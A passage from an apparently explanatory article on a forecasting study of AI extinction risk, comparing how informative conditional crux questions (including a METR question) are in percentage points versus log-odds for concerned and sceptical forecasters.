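| Extinction-capable technology | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The technology question is twice as informative as the question about superforecasters' opinions when measured in percentage points, but less than half as informative in log-odds. The opinions question does better in log-odds mainly because a "no", which is 95% likely, would cut the estimated risk by more than a factor of three. The medians come from different people, so the calculation describes a hypothetical sceptic, but it shows that the choice of scale can change which question is more informative.

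The scale also affects which answer to the METR question would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The comparison uses each group's median forecast at the start of the project and its median forecast given the answer.

| | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecasts | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
| If "yes" | 25% | 1% | 24.0 | 3.50 |
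| If "no" | 22.8% | 0.10% | 22.7 | 5.69 |

Measured in percentage points, a reassuring answer narrows the gap more, because it lowers the concerned group's forecast by about two points. Measured in log-odds, an alarming answer narrows it far more, because it raises the sceptics' forecast tenfold. Log-odds is the more useful measure for someone who would buy a safeguard if the risk exceeded 0.5%, since only the sceptics' forecast crosses that threshold.

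Conditional forecasts also have weaknesses. Participants asked "what if governments regulate AI?" could consider what regulation would do, or what it would reveal about how dangerous AI had become. Rosenberg and colleagues think most did the latter, so the answers don't show which policies would reduce the risk. The most informative question for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. That may be sensible to watch, but it leaves open what would change those people's minds.

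The near-term questions will at least resolve. The median concerned participant gave the METR question a 25% chance of a "yes", and the median sceptic gave it 1%. A "yes" would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics' by about 1.3 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute considers it an open question how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in either group's forecasts for 2100.
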